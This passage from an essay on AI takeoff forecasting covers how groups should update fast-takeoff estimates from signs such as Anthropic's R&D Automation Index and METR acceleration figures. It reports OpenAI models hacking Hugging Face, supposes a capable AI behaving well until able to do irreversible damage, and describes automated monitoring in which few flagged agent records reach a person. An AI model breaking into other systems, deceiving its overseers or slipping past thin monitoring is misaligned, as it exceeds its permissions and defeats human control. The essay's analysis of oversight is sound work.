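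If the sign doesn't appear by the deadline, the group should lower its estimate, because a group that reacts only when signs appear can only become more confident of fast takeoff. Suppose the group puts the probability of fast takeoff at 5%, and the sign has a 40% chance of appearing by the deadline if takeoff will be fast and a 10% chance if it will be slow. The sign's absence would lower the estimate to 3.4%. If the chances were 80% and 20%, its absence would lower the estimate to 1.3%. The sign's appearance would raise the estimate to 17% in either case.

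Two signs that share a cause should count for little more than one. Two independent signs of this strength would raise the probability from 5% to 46%. But if both appeared because one laboratory had started using AI more heavily in its research, the probability should stay close to 17%, the estimate after one sign.

A sign must also come early enough to act on. If a group needs a year to hire and train people, a sign that appears three months before takeoff comes too late to change what the group contributes, though it can still change the group's estimate of how likely a fast takeoff is. The group may do better with an earlier, less reliable sign, even if that sometimes means moving people unnecessarily. It should also find out whether other groups plan to move people in response to the same sign.

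### What the laboratories' measures show

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a measure that could help planners decide when to change the split. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes this measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development is done by Claude, the company's own AI system. Anthropic bases the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages and uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. On that scale, AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

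That is a very large change in six months, but the index measures who does the research, not how quickly it progresses. Companies would also hand more work to AI in a slow takeoff. If a group thinks such a rise is 1.5 times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming than if it isn't, its estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff should go from 5% to only about 7%.

The pace of progress is a better sign. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards, includes a threshold of a sustained twofold acceleration. In November METR published the outside estimate of Anthropic's pace that moved several forecasters towards a fast scenario. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader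 range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that share.

Some of this evidence comes from METR, an outside organisation that interviewed Anthropic's staff and saw results for unreleased models. But METR based the estimate of 1.9 on Anthropic's index of benchmarks, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the published report. METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

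A rule also needs precise wording. With an estimate of 1.9, a group that had promised to act when the central estimate reached 2 would do nothing, while one that had promised to act when the confidence interval included 2 would move its staff. Both would have to decide how long an acceleration must last to count as sustained. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy.

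A steady doubling of the pace would not be a fast takeoff. If going from human-level AI to far more capable AI would take ten years at the old pace, it would take five years at twice that pace, and finishing in six months would require 20 times that pace. The doubling matters mainly because it might be an early part of a much larger acceleration. McCandlish says METR thinks the pace could increase further by default.

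OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a less useful sign, because OpenAI will decide whether it has met the target and research may speed up a great deal before then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic's argument in an earlier risk report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also doubts that staff surveys are reliable. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while Diario Popular puts the measured acceleration of the company's progress at about twofold.

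Outsiders can't easily replace these measures with their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its main measures. A funder unsure about takeoff speed has a good reason to pay for such evaluators, since their findings would help it divide its budget in either scenario.

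### Whether the pauses of 2026 show that warnings come in time

Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI reportedly also shelved a planned model release. These decisions are good evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop when its systems misbehave, despite strong competition. They fit Hanson's expectation that people deal with most problems when they appear.

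But OpenAI paused after its models had broken into another company's systems. A more capable AI might do irreversible damage the first time, or behave well until it was able to do such damage. The break-in is also a warning about control that reveals little about takeoff speed, because AI agents could hack a company years before a slow takeoff as easily as weeks before a fast one. The incident should therefore hardly change a group's 5%.

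The pauses also happened while progress was fairly slow compared with a fast takeoff. Suppose a company takes a month to notice a problem, investigate it and stop training. In that time, its AI would gain two months' worth of progress at twice the old pace, and 20 months' worth at 20 times the old pace. In the faster case, the system the company paused might be far more dangerous than the one that first showed the problem.

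People also have to notice the warning. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that one monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work each week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person. That may be enough if the automated monitors reliably pick out the most serious cases, but people would see very little of what the monitors missed.

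One company's pause doesn't stop the others. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, yet METR found that Anthropic was still progressing at nearly twice its earlier pace in October. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) quotes Anthropic arguing that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the development of the most advanced AI. According to Ghaffary, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, so for now a pause depends on what each company is willing to do.

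Whether pauses work affects how a group should divide its effort. In the earlier break-even example, a warning that let people do 100 units of work before a fast takeoff, instead of 10, raised the break-even probability from 1% to 9%. A group that gave fast takeoff a 5% chance and could count on such a warning should put its next unit of work into slow takeoff. The pauses of 2026 are too little evidence to count on such a warning. The evidence would be stronger if several competing laboratories stopped within days of the same warning and outside inspectors could confirm it. A group could add that to its list of signs now.
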